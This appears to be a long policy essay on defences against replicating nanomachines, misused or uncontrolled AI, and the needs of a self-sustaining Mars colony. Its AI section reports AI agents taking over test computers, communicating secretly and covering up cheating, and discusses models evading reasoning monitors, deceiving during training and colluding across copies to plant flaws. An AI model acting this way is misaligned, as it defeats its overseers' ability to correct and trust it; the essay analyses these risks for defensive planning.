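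A shield against replicators would also fail to stop weapons that are easier to build. Phoenix and Drexler thought that ordinary weapons made in a molecular factory would be simpler to build than grey goo and more attractive to governments, and they considered arms control the more useful subject. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the changes that advanced AI could bring, gives the example of ten billion drones, each the size of a large beetle. That is more than one for every person alive, and they would take up about 160,000 cubic metres, which is small enough to fit in one large aircraft hangar.

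Drones like these would not grow outdoors or produce the heat that exposes a replicating swarm. An attacker could make them in a closed building and release them all at once. The defender would not get the early phase, when the threat is still small, that NanoShield depends on.

### Whether replicators would work at room temperature

Freitas later found reason to doubt that diamond-like replicators could function outdoors. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”*, he reported that, in his calculations with Ralph Merkle, diamond mechanosynthesis was extremely reliable at about −193 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, unwanted reactions might compete with several critical steps. One wrong bond could ruin the product, because each atom's position depends on the atoms already in place. A desktop factory could deal with these errors by using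 a small refrigerator and repeated checks, but a microscopic machine has no room for either.

Very small error rates would be enough to slow replication greatly. Suppose a copy requires 70 million placements and fails if any is wrong. If one placement in 100 million goes wrong, about half the copies work. If one in 10 million goes wrong, fewer than one copy in 1,000 works. At that higher error rate, a machine able to discard failed copies would still multiply, but each working copy would take more than a day on average instead of 100 seconds.

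Freitas asked for $30,000 to study the question. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (January 2008) announced that the fund would pay for this study first. The foundation's spokesman, Van Nedervelde, said it would not soon be financing "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms" (utility fog is a proposed swarm of tiny linked robots). The foundation's page on the study contains a proposal and a budget but no result.

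The study would have been good value for money, since it might have shown that one version of the threat was impossible. But that result would have applied only to machines that build with rigid carbon. Bacteria copy themselves at room temperature because they repair many errors and tolerate others, so thermal censorship would not rule out replicators closer to biology.

### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

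According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted in 1986 that molecular assemblers would exist within 30 years. In 2015, Drexler and Phoenix told GiveWell that a form of the technology advanced enough to be dangerous might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Both dates have passed, but GiveWell found no focused research effort in 2015, so the second forecast was never properly tested.

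Experts have not agreed on whether the technology is possible. According to GiveWell, a review by the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could yet predict such a system's speed, error rate or range of products. Britain's Royal Society saw no evidence that the machines were possible, though GiveWell thinks the Society's criticism may have concerned an older version of the idea.

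Progress has been fastest with soft biological materials. Drexler argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI has removed the obstacle that held the field back for 40 years, the difficulty of designing proteins. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for protein design, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts protein structures. In 2022, Baker's laboratory reported protein axles and rotors that fit together as designed, but they have no motor, and random molecular motion turns them.

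DNA machines have come further in some respects. In 2018 Kopperger, Simmel and colleagues described a DNA arm that they could steer with electric fields, and in 2022 Pumm, Dietz and colleagues described a DNA motor that turns in a chosen direction. In 2017 He, Seeman and colleagues reported rafts of folded DNA that multiplied exponentially. The researchers had to supply the DNA parts and repeatedly change the temperature and light, so the rafts could not have multiplied outside the laboratory. The rafts are an encouraging example of Phoenix and Drexler's point that replicators need not be free-living.

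Drexler hopes to use soft machines to build harder ones. Richard Jones, a physicist whom GiveWell interviewed, doubted that this would work. Other researchers skip the soft stage and place atoms with the fine tip of a scanning microscope. A mailing-list post, *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, quotes a recent paper on building carbon structures this way while controlling the position and chemistry of each step. Its researchers call the method "a foundational capability", which is fair, but a microscope that places carbon on a surface is still very far from a machine that could copy itself, let alone one that could use plants as raw material.

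AI could bring self-replicating nanotechnology sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human researchers will produce a century's technological progress in less than ten years, and lists molecular manufacturing among the possible dangers. It also predicts slower gains where research depends on slow or expensive experiments, as much nanotechnology research does. The missed forecasts are therefore a reason to doubt any date, but only a weak reason to assume that the technology will never arrive. If it arrives through biology, the first dangerous replicator may look more like a mirror bacterium than one of Drexler's machines.

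### Defending against a machine nobody has designed

People can prepare the detection half of a shield in advance. Any replicator that grows quickly on living matter must release heat, whatever its design. Freitas recommended continuous infrared monitoring from geostationary satellites, and weather satellites in that orbit already spot large fires within minutes. Adding software that flags hot spots with no ordinary explanation would cost little and would help firefighters in the meantime.

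The half that destroys replicators would be hard to develop today. In the model above, the outcome depends on a, the rate at which defenders find their targets, and that depends on recognising them. If a disguise cut a by more than half in the example, replicators would multiply faster than the 1,000 defenders could destroy them, however few replicators there were at the start. Freitas therefore called for research on telling friend from foe, but researchers have no hostile replicators to examine. Vaccine developers can prepare a prototype for each dangerous family of viruses because they have specimens. Someone designing a nanorobot shield today would have to guess the replicators' materials, size and source of energy, and would have no nanorobots to build the shield from.

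Spending money on a NanoShield now would therefore be wasteful. A ban makes more sense, and in 2000 Freitas proposed an immediate international moratorium on machines that forage and replicate by themselves, with exceptions for biology and computer simulations. The moratorium would cost industry very little if Phoenix and Drexler are right that factories don't need such machines. Drexler has also suggested designing the factories to make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. That could restrain ordinary users, but not a government that builds its own factories.

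Waiting is also safer here than with engineered viruses. The people GiveWell interviewed thought that someone who followed the field closely would be extremely unlikely to miss a dangerous capability approaching, unless it came from a secret effort like the Manhattan Project. AI has made this less certain since 2015, because it could greatly shorten the time between an early sign and a working machine. Paying a few specialists to watch the field and publish what they find would be a sensible precaution.

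Supporting the technology itself is a harder decision. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, but GiveWell was unsure whether faster progress would be desirable. The same research would speed the development of both defences and replicators, and nobody has shown that the defences would come first.

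## Defences against misused or uncontrolled AI

AI systems that can do serious damage are already on sale, so researchers can test defences against them, which they cannot do with hostile nanorobots. These AI systems create two separate problems. In misuse, people direct a system to break into computers, design a pathogen or deceive the public. In loss of control, the system pursues harmful goals that its makers never intended.

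Some defences work against both misused and uncontrolled AI, because a human attacker and a runaway AI need the same vulnerabilities. Buterin matches a defence to each of his three takeover routes: secure software against hacking, biodefence against a plague, and better ways of judging information against manipulation. A well-secured server keeps out both criminals and rogue programs, and a DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing whether a person or an AI placed it.

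Loss of control is still harder to defend against than misuse, because the AI may be more capable than the defenders and may be running their defences. Software security shows how well defenders do when they face neither problem.

### Kurzweil's computer viruses

Kurzweil cited computer viruses, which had remained only a nuisance, as evidence that defence can keep pace with threats. In his statement on Edge, he attributed this to the absence of slow regulation and wanted the same for biology.

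Malicious software has since become much more than a nuisance. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry program spread through computers whose owners had not installed the fix, and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. No regulator had delayed the fix, but too few people had installed it to stop the attack.

AI has made the earlier steps much faster. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, finished a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws by themselves. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

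Anthropic started a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to search their own software for flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). By October Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software. More than 33,000 of all these flaws have been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners and believes the true impact is at least five times as large.

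Repairs have lagged far behind, at least where outsiders can see them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the position on 22 May for 281 open-source projects:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found | 23,019 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Judged real | 1,726 |
| Reports sent to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
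| Fixes completed | 97 |

The firms probably checked the most promising findings, so the rest may contain many more false alarms. The model also rated severity too high. Of the flaws that later entered the public catalogue, it had rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating.

The security company VulnCheck reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's public ledger held 37,966 findings by 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but recorded only 15 more fixes. Much of the work of assessing the findings falls to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

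VulnCheck went too far in calling the ledger's numbers a "staggering failure". As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Companies with paid engineers may be doing much better than volunteers, but outsiders can't check this.

The backlog is evidence against Kurzweil's explanation. Nobody needs a regulator's permission to repair an open-source program, yet thousands of reports are still unreviewed. Light regulation lets defenders move quickly, but it doesn't supply the people or give anyone a reason to pay them. In a July survey of more than 80 American security leaders, also reported by Help Net Security, 37 percent said the biggest barrier to securing the software they depend on was detecting more flaws than they could fix. Only 11 percent planned to invest next in more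 detection.

### The race to install the fix

Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. AI makes this much easier. In a test by Anthropic on 50 known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's other protections, so attacking a real copy of Firefox would be harder. But Anthropic also used AI to turn a known flaw in Linux into an attack that gave full control of the machine, in under a day and for less than $2,000. Waiting for the next monthly maintenance day to install a fix is now much riskier than when developing such an attack took skilled people weeks.

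Early access gives defenders a head start, and a simple model shows how much it is worth. Suppose defenders find every flaw on the first day and need T weeks on average to repair one and install the fix. Suppose also that any flaw still open is as likely to close in one week as in the next. If attackers get the same tool after H weeks, the share of flaws still open is

e^(−H/T)

| Average time to repair and install | Still open after an 8-week head start | Still open after 16 weeks |
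|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 67% | 45% |
| 10 weeks | 45% | 20% |
| 5 weeks | 20% | 4% |

Defenders gain as much from installing fixes twice as fast as from doubling their head start. Amodei wrote, in a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but did not release them generally until June, and that many companies secured their systems in the meantime. Partners who got access in April had a head start of two to three months. A bank that updates its computers automatically could do a lot in that time, while a hospital with a scanner whose maker no longer supports its software could do very little.

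Models with this kind of ability are now on general sale. OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own scale (thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and has restricted what users can do with them. But *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls such restrictions notoriously brittle and adds that openly released models are not far behind the leading ones.

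Attackers have made little visible use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck has traced 442 of these flaws in the public catalogue and knows of attacks on only two. This is mildly reassuring, but the count doesn't measure how often people use AI to attack, and careful intruders hide their methods.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender has the advantage once both sides can find almost every software flaw, and AI could bring that stage much sooner. The defender gains only if people fix old flaws faster than programmers write new ones, and if owners install the fixes. Phones and browsers, which update themselves, have a good chance of becoming safer, but old industrial and medical equipment will probably become more dangerous before it becomes safer.

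### Misuse in biology

The cheapest protection against misuse is a safeguard inside the model, but it covers only that model, and only while it is switched on. Anthropic runs filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons, and Amodei says the company has blocked possible attempts. He also admits that the filters obstruct ordinary biologists, who presumably include people working on vaccines. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models for eleven months from May 2025.

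DNA screening, respirators and clean air protect people regardless of which AI model an attacker has used. Generous and colleagues consider this kind of civil defence a promising response but doubt it will be ready, because governments have always been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear.

### When the AI is the adversary

A defence that stops today's AI may not stop next year's. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to AI risk, gives the example of the game of Go. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one against the best. If AI improves as quickly at hacking or persuasion, defenders could fall hopelessly behind even if they make no mistakes.

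In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that recalling an AI with the wrong goals, as one would a faulty product, might not work. The AI could behave well in training and afterwards, so people would keep trusting it. By the time they discovered the deception, it might have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. Generous and colleagues add that such an AI might be impossible to deter, since its motives would differ from those of any human enemy.

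AI systems write code, search it for flaws and monitor other AI systems. If copies of one model did all these jobs, a fault in its goals could cause them all to fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure. One copy could plant a weakness in a program, another could approve the code, and a third could ignore the warning signs. Such a system could compromise most defences on Earth, and it might be able to compromise a space colony too.

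Independent checks can help even if they miss most problems. Suppose human reviewers catch only 5 percent of the weaknesses an AI plants. If it plants 20, they have a 64 percent chance of catching at least one, which could be enough to expose it. But an AI that planted only one would have a 95 percent chance of escaping notice. Weak checks can therefore force a hostile AI to act sparingly, which makes its task harder, but they can't rule out a single well-chosen attack.

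AI models are getting harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In thezvi's view, monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions can, for now, catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Some AI agents have already taken control of computers they were not supposed to control. In the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the group of computers running the test. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main difference is that agents attempting a takeover would treat humans as obstacles and aim for complete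 control.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that the agents communicated secretly, broke into outside databases and covered up cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. It says the necessary remedies will probably be less sweeping than the warnings suggest. Closing security holes helps protect a computer whether or not the agents acted of their own volition, but the question still matters because an AI with a lasting aim would keep looking for other holes.

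### Safe because it is not yet capable enough

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as very low, and in August it raised the rating to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In October they judged that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

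The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is not a thorough inspection. Its reasoning still matters to a funder. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, each improvement in their abilities makes them less safe.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't judge how strong the evidence for the speedup is.

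No one has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but that training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. A funder can count the software flaws that remain unfixed, but has no comparable number for loss of control.

### Buying time, halting or fixing the AI itself

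Legal liability is one of Buterin's two stopgaps. He would place it first on users, because they decide what an AI does, and also on the companies that supply and develop it. He suggests extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe. This is his best idea for software security, because it would give owners a strong reason to install fixes. But a lawsuit is useless after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay, and Buterin concedes that liability would not restrain the military.

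Buterin's other stopgap, a "soft pause", would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a lock that let them run only if three international bodies each signed a weekly approval. The approval would cover every device or none, so no government could exempt its own machines. Laptops and phones would be unaffected.

The lock would have to be in place long before the emergency. Suppose total computing power doubles every year, every new industrial chip carries a lock from now on, and nobody retires the old ones. After t years, the share of computing power without a lock is 1/2^t. Officials could therefore use the locks to cut computing power by 90 percent after about 3.3 years and by 99 percent after about 6.6. They could shut down large data centres sooner by other means, but that would require the kind of enforcement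 the lock was supposed to replace.

A soft pause would also switch off much of the AI that defenders use to find flaws or design vaccines. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Covid-19 vaccines took about one year instead of ten, which suggests a much smaller gain. Even so, two years would be enough to repair a great deal of software. Buterin accepts that the pause could only be temporary, because a laptop five years from now will probably be able to do what a supercomputer can do today.

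MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to develop and deploy protective technologies as soon as possible, because AI could speed up research far more than it speeds up institutions. If research became ten times faster, institutions would face something like today's pace of research with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. The backlog of software repairs looks like an early example, since AI has multiplied the reports of flaws but not the people who check them. This is a good reason to decide in advance who may order an emergency update, and to rehearse the process.

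Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, and they favour a halt. They rate the risks of both misuse and loss of control as high if governments continue to regulate AI lightly. Bensinger and colleagues believe that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. If they are right, outside defences would help only against weaker systems and human attackers. People already face those dangers, so even someone who agrees with MIRI has reason to pay for secure software.

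Other researchers put alignment first, since an AI with acceptable goals would not need outside defences to contain it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Christiano reports that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the proposed remedies can be relied on yet. Alignment would not prevent misuse if it only meant that the AI obeyed its user.

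How much defences can achieve depends on how long AI remains dangerous but containable. Christiano sees a reasonable chance that companies will build AI far better than humans at almost everything within a year (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Mother Jones reports that even most people who share his fears expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. Companies could secure little beyond some critical systems in one year, but in five years they could replace much of the equipment that nobody can repair today.

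Slowing AI down would depend on good security. Christiano warns that if a company held back a very powerful model, someone might well steal it or the methods for building it. Better protection for the leading companies' computers would therefore help people who want a halt as well as those who don't.

### Building defences with the dangerous tool

Using AI to build defences may speed up the danger, because the income from selling a model that finds flaws helps pay for a more capable successor. Generous and colleagues see no other way to learn what an enemy might find, so they want national laboratories to search on a large scale for new threats that AI could create. Such a search could give warning years early, but it would also produce a collection of attacks that a spy, or an AI system with access to it, could steal.

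A common argument is that the same capabilities will arrive anyway, so defenders should have them first. This is convincing for a model that already exists and that rivals will soon match, because giving it to software maintainers a few months before everyone else adds little danger and lets them fix some flaws. It is a much weaker reason to build a more powerful model, since each company that builds one gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Even if the capabilities will arrive anyway, a later arrival would give defenders time they need to install fixes that have already been released.

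A funder can avoid most of this dilemma by paying for the slow steps. Maintainers need money to check reports and write fixes, hospitals need equipment that updates itself, and water companies need to be able to run their pumps by hand. None of this requires AI more capable than what is already on sale.

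## What a colony needs to survive without Earth

A colony has to be self-sustaining to protect humanity when every defence on Earth has failed. Elon Musk, chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, has said the test is whether the colony would die out if ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason. Lasting a few decades on stored supplies would only postpone extinction. The colonists would have to keep replacing their air, food, machines and population, with enough left over for the colony to grow.

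The crew of the International Space Station recover about 98 percent of their water, but without deliveries they would run out of food within months.

### Air, water and food

Plants can do most of the recycling. They absorb the carbon dioxide people breathe out, give off oxygen, purify water by evaporating it through their leaves, and provide food. Microbes turn waste back into fertiliser. A system's closure is the share of its material needs that it meets by recycling or local production.

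In 1972, Soviet scientists began sealed trials at BIOS-3, a building in Krasnoyarsk (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, *Bios-3*, 1997). Crews of two or three lived there for three to six months. *Closed Life Support Systems* (Gitelzon, Degermendzhi and Tikhomirov) reports that the system met all their needs for air and water and more than half their need for food. In one five-month run, two people lived with 63 square metres of crops under constant lamplight and reached 91 percent closure. They supplemented the crops with stored food, including dried meat, and did not recycle their solid waste.

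Biosphere 2, the Arizona habitat whose failure made Aaronson doubt space colonies, was far more ambitious. Eight people spent two years, from 1991 to 1993, under 12,700 square metres of sealed glass with a small rainforest, a savanna, an ocean and a farm. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* puts its material closure at effectively 100 percent, but that figure measures how well the habitat was sealed. Oxygen fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent in 16 months, equivalent to living at an altitude of around 4,000 metres. Microbes in the rich farm soil used up oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the bare concrete absorbed much of it first. The managers had to pump in oxygen from outside. The crew also lost a lot of weight because they grew only about four-fifths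 of their food.

The best result so far comes from Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory at Beihang University in Beijing. Two groups of four volunteers took turns living there for a total of 370 days in 2017 and 2018, and the longest stay was 200 days. They recycled all their oxygen and water and grew 73 percent of their food by dry weight. Overall closure was 98.2 percent, though they recovered only 67 percent of their solid waste.

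That 98.2 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because closure is measured by weight and most of the weight is water. Each volunteer used about 18.6 kg of water a day, compared with well under a kilogram each of oxygen and dry food. A crew would starve without food from outside in a system that recycled all its air and water but grew no food, yet that system would still have about 97 percent closure.

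Small sealed systems also have little spare capacity. In an earlier 105-day trial at Lunar Palace, 69 square metres of plants could absorb the carbon dioxide from one man and two women but not from three men, according to *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*. In the 370-day trial, the second group breathed out about 10 percent more carbon dioxide than the first. The gas built up until it slowed the plants' growth, so they absorbed even less of it. The team corrected this by adjusting the lighting and how fast waste fermented.

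They also deliberately cut the power for up to four hours, and carbon dioxide rose by about 250 to 310 parts per million each hour. At that rate, it would climb from 600 to 5,000 parts per million, enough to harm the plants, in 14 to 18 hours. Chemical scrubbers could remove the carbon dioxide instead, but someone would have to keep them running. ZME Science (2018) reports that the laboratory also had unplanned blackouts.

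These experiments show that a handful of people can live mostly on recycled matter for a year or two. However, Lunar Palace got electricity and spare parts from Beijing, and it had no vacuum outside its walls. Even at normal outside pressure, the laboratory leaked 0.043 percent of its air a day, or nearly 15 percent a year. Colonists on Mars wouldn't need perfect recycling, because they could replace lost water and oxygen using local ice and carbon dioxide, but they would need mines and chemical plants to do so.

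Few organisations are working on the problem. NASA cancelled its programme after 2004 and demolished the test building, and the United States now relies on delivering food. *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems* (Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues, 2025) found that only China had an official programme for a fully integrated system of this kind. Europe's long-running programme has never run a test with people sealed inside. More trials would be cheap by the standards of spaceflight and would also help anyone designing a sealed refuge on Earth.

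### Feeding a million people

Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt of the University of Central Florida modelled a Mars settlement that grows to a million people. Smithsonian magazine's *A Million People on Mars May Not Be Wishful Thinking* explains that they followed a plan sketched by Musk, in which about 12 people land first, ships carrying 100 to 200 passengers each then leave at every launch opportunity, roughly every 26 months, and the settlers have children. The settlement could feed itself within 100 years, according to the study's publisher, Mary Ann Liebert (2019). Astronomy reports that it would import much of its food at first, and that the main limit would be making enough space suitable for growing crops.

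In the Lunar Palace experiment, four people grew 73 percent of their food on 120 square metres of crops, so a full diet at the same yield takes about 41 square metres per person. A million people would need 41 square kilometres of pressurised growing surface, though they could stack it on shelves. Lighting it as brightly as BIOS-3, with lamps that turn half their electricity into light the plants can use, would take about 11 gigawatts, the output of roughly 11 large nuclear reactors. Sunlight would save electricity, but it is less than half as strong on Mars as on Earth, and greenhouses there would have to hold in their air against a near-vacuum.

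Cannon told Space.com, in *How to Feed a Mars Colony of 1 Million People*, that food is "probably going to be the hardest thing to make locally on Mars". That may be true in the early decades, when food makes up much of the cargo, but it is doubtful in the long run, because the colonists would also have to make the lamps, pumps and control systems that the farm runs on.

### How many people

Estimates of the smallest viable colony run from 22 people to tens of thousands. They differ so much mainly because they answer different questions.

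*An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) gives the lowest estimate of how many settlers are needed. It simulated settlers of four personality types who shared essential jobs, coped with accidents and sometimes left or died. Starting with 22 people was enough to keep the population at ten or more for 28 years, apart from brief dips. But the simulated settlers always had plenty of supplies, so the model shows how small an outpost can be while Earth supports it.

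Jean-Marc Salotti, an engineer in Bordeaux, asked in a 2020 paper how many settlers could survive on Mars alone, and arrived at 110. He compared the hours of work that survival requires with the hours that the settlers have. Some work, such as growing food, increases with every extra person. Other work, such as running a smelter, they can share. A simplified version of the argument is

n ≥ F / (c − p)

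where n is the number of settlers, F is the shared work in hours a year, c is the hours each person can work, and p is the work each extra person adds. If c is 3,000, p is 2,000 and F is 110,000 (numbers chosen to reproduce his answer), 110 people are enough. If the shared work is ten times as great, the colony needs 1,100. If p is also 2,900 instead of 2,000, it needs 11,000.

The estimate is therefore no more reliable than the guess about how much work survival takes. Salotti assumed that the settlers start with suitable equipment and then live simply, making what they can. Nobody knows how many hours of work it takes to keep a town alive on Mars, and F may be enormous because it includes every mine, furnace and workshop in the supply chain. Salotti also left out genetics.

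Small populations lose genetic variety as some people's genes drop out by chance. If N people contribute equally to each generation, the share of the original variety that remains after t generations is roughly

(1 − 1/(2N))^t

A colony of 110 people would keep 96 percent of its genetic diversity after ten generations and 83 percent after 40, or about a thousand years. In practice, some people have many children and others have none. If that makes the colony lose diversity as fast as one a third of its size, only 58 percent would remain after 40 generations. People would also find it increasingly hard to avoid marrying relatives.

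The anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated in 2014 that a starship on a five-generation voyage should carry 14,000 to 44,000 people. He wanted a population large enough for people to marry whom they liked and for its genetic diversity to withstand an epidemic or another disaster on the way. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that a starting crew of 98 could sustain a 6,300-year voyage if it strictly controlled who had children together. A stock of sperm and embryos would also reduce the number of living people needed for genetic diversity, as long as it could be kept frozen.

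| Estimate | Smallest starting population | What makes it high or low |
|---|---|---|
| *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* | 22 | Earth keeps sending supplies |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | Controlled breeding, no industry to run |
| Salotti | 110 | Simple living, no genetics |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | Free choice of partners, margin for disaster |

None of these is a good estimate for an industrial society. A colony of 110 might have one surgeon and one person who understands the reactor, and a single fire could kill both. For genetic reasons, a colony that lets its people choose their partners needs a minimum population somewhere in the thousands, but it probably needs more people than that to cover all the necessary trades.

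Colonists also have to want children. A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to replace itself, and many rich countries now have about 1.5. At that rate, each generation is about 71 percent the size of the one before, so a million colonists would have about 260,000 descendants four generations later. High immigration from Earth would make up for the missing births, so the population would not start to shrink until the ships stopped coming.

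### Gravity, radiation and children

Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX's Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* (2026) calls human reproduction on another planet an untested assumption. This seems right, since no mammal has yet gone from conception to birth in space. Rats have spent part of a pregnancy in orbit and then given birth normally on Earth. Mouse embryos have developed for a few days aboard the space station, and freeze-dried mouse sperm that spent nearly six years there produced healthy pups on Earth. These results are encouraging for the earliest stages of reproduction, but they don't cover birth, childhood or the next generation in space.

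Almost all this evidence also comes from weightlessness, while gravity is 38 percent of Earth's on Mars and 17 percent on the Moon. Astronauts who don't exercise enough lose 1 to 1.5 percent of the bone in their hips each month in orbit. Partial gravity might prevent most of that loss or very little of it. The longest anyone has lived in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon in 1972. Children born in a colony would have to develop their bones and muscles in it.

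Researchers could test whether mice can reproduce in Martian gravity by breeding them for several generations in an orbiting centrifuge. Japanese scientists already keep mice in a small centrifuge on the space station for weeks at a time. If mice failed to breed in Martian gravity, planners would know, before spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a colony, that its people might not be able to have healthy children. If the mice bred normally, there would be much less uncertainty about human pregnancy, though some would remain.

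NASA's Curiosity rover measured a radiation dose of about 0.64 millisieverts a day on the Martian surface and about 1.8 on the way there (a millisievert is a unit of dose adjusted for biological harm). A six-month trip would give a passenger about 330 millisieverts, more than half of the 600 that NASA allows an astronaut over a career. Someone living unshielded on the surface would receive about another 230 a year, compared with around 3 from natural sources on Earth.

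A few metres of soil overhead would block most of the radiation. But colonists who spent a tenth of their time outdoors would still receive 23 millisieverts a year, slightly more than the average of 20 that international guidelines allow radiation workers. The same guidelines limit the dose to a pregnant worker's fetus to about 1 millisievert, which it would exceed in less than two days on the open surface. Adults could probably accept such risks, as miners and smokers do. In practice, most people, and nearly all pregnant women and children, would live underground.

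### Making the last one percent

Mars has the raw materials for metals, plastics, glass and fuel, as Donofrio (2021) argues in *Plan for Building a 1000 Person Martian Colony*. Turning them into everything an industrial society uses is much harder. Suppose each colonist needs 10 tonnes of goods a year, including building materials and replacement machinery, and the colony makes 99 percent of this itself. A colony of a million people would still need 100,000 tonnes from Earth each year, or 100 kg per person.

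The next table shows how much depends on that last percent. It assumes that each ship lands 100 tonnes, ships can leave every 26 months, and the colony has stored 200,000 tonnes of imported goods.

| Share made locally | Yearly imports | Ships at each opportunity | How long the store lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000,000 tonnes | 21,667 | 10 weeks |
| 99% | 100,000 tonnes | 2,167 | 2 years |
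| 99.9% | 10,000 tonnes | 217 | 20 years |
| 99.99% | 1,000 tonnes | 22 | 200 years |

At 99 percent, the colony would run out before the next launch opportunity. Rationing would help, but the averages in the table overstate how long the colony would last, because the goods that colonists can't make are the ones that everything else depends on. If 10 percent of a colony's pump controllers fail each year and nobody can replace them, 59 percent still work after five years and 35 percent after ten. The farms and the air plant would stop long before the warehouse was empty.

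Microchips are the clearest example of a product that a colony would struggle to make without Earth. A modern chip factory costs around $20 billion. Its most advanced printing machine weighs more than 150 tonnes, contains over 100,000 parts, and comes from a single Dutch company with thousands of suppliers. The factory also needs extremely pure silicon, gases and chemicals, each from another specialised plant. Much cruder chips could run a pump, and a hobbyist in New Jersey has made simple ones in a garage, using second-hand equipment and bought chemicals. But crude chips would not run the advanced robots that a colony short of people would badly want.

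The difficulty with medicines is their variety. The World Health Organization lists about 500 as essential. A colony might need only a few kilograms of some each year, but each has its own ingredients, manufacturing process and tests. Engineered microbes could make insulin and some other drugs in small tanks. Many vaccines and biological drugs spoil within a few years, even in a refrigerator, so the colonists could not rely on a stockpile of these.

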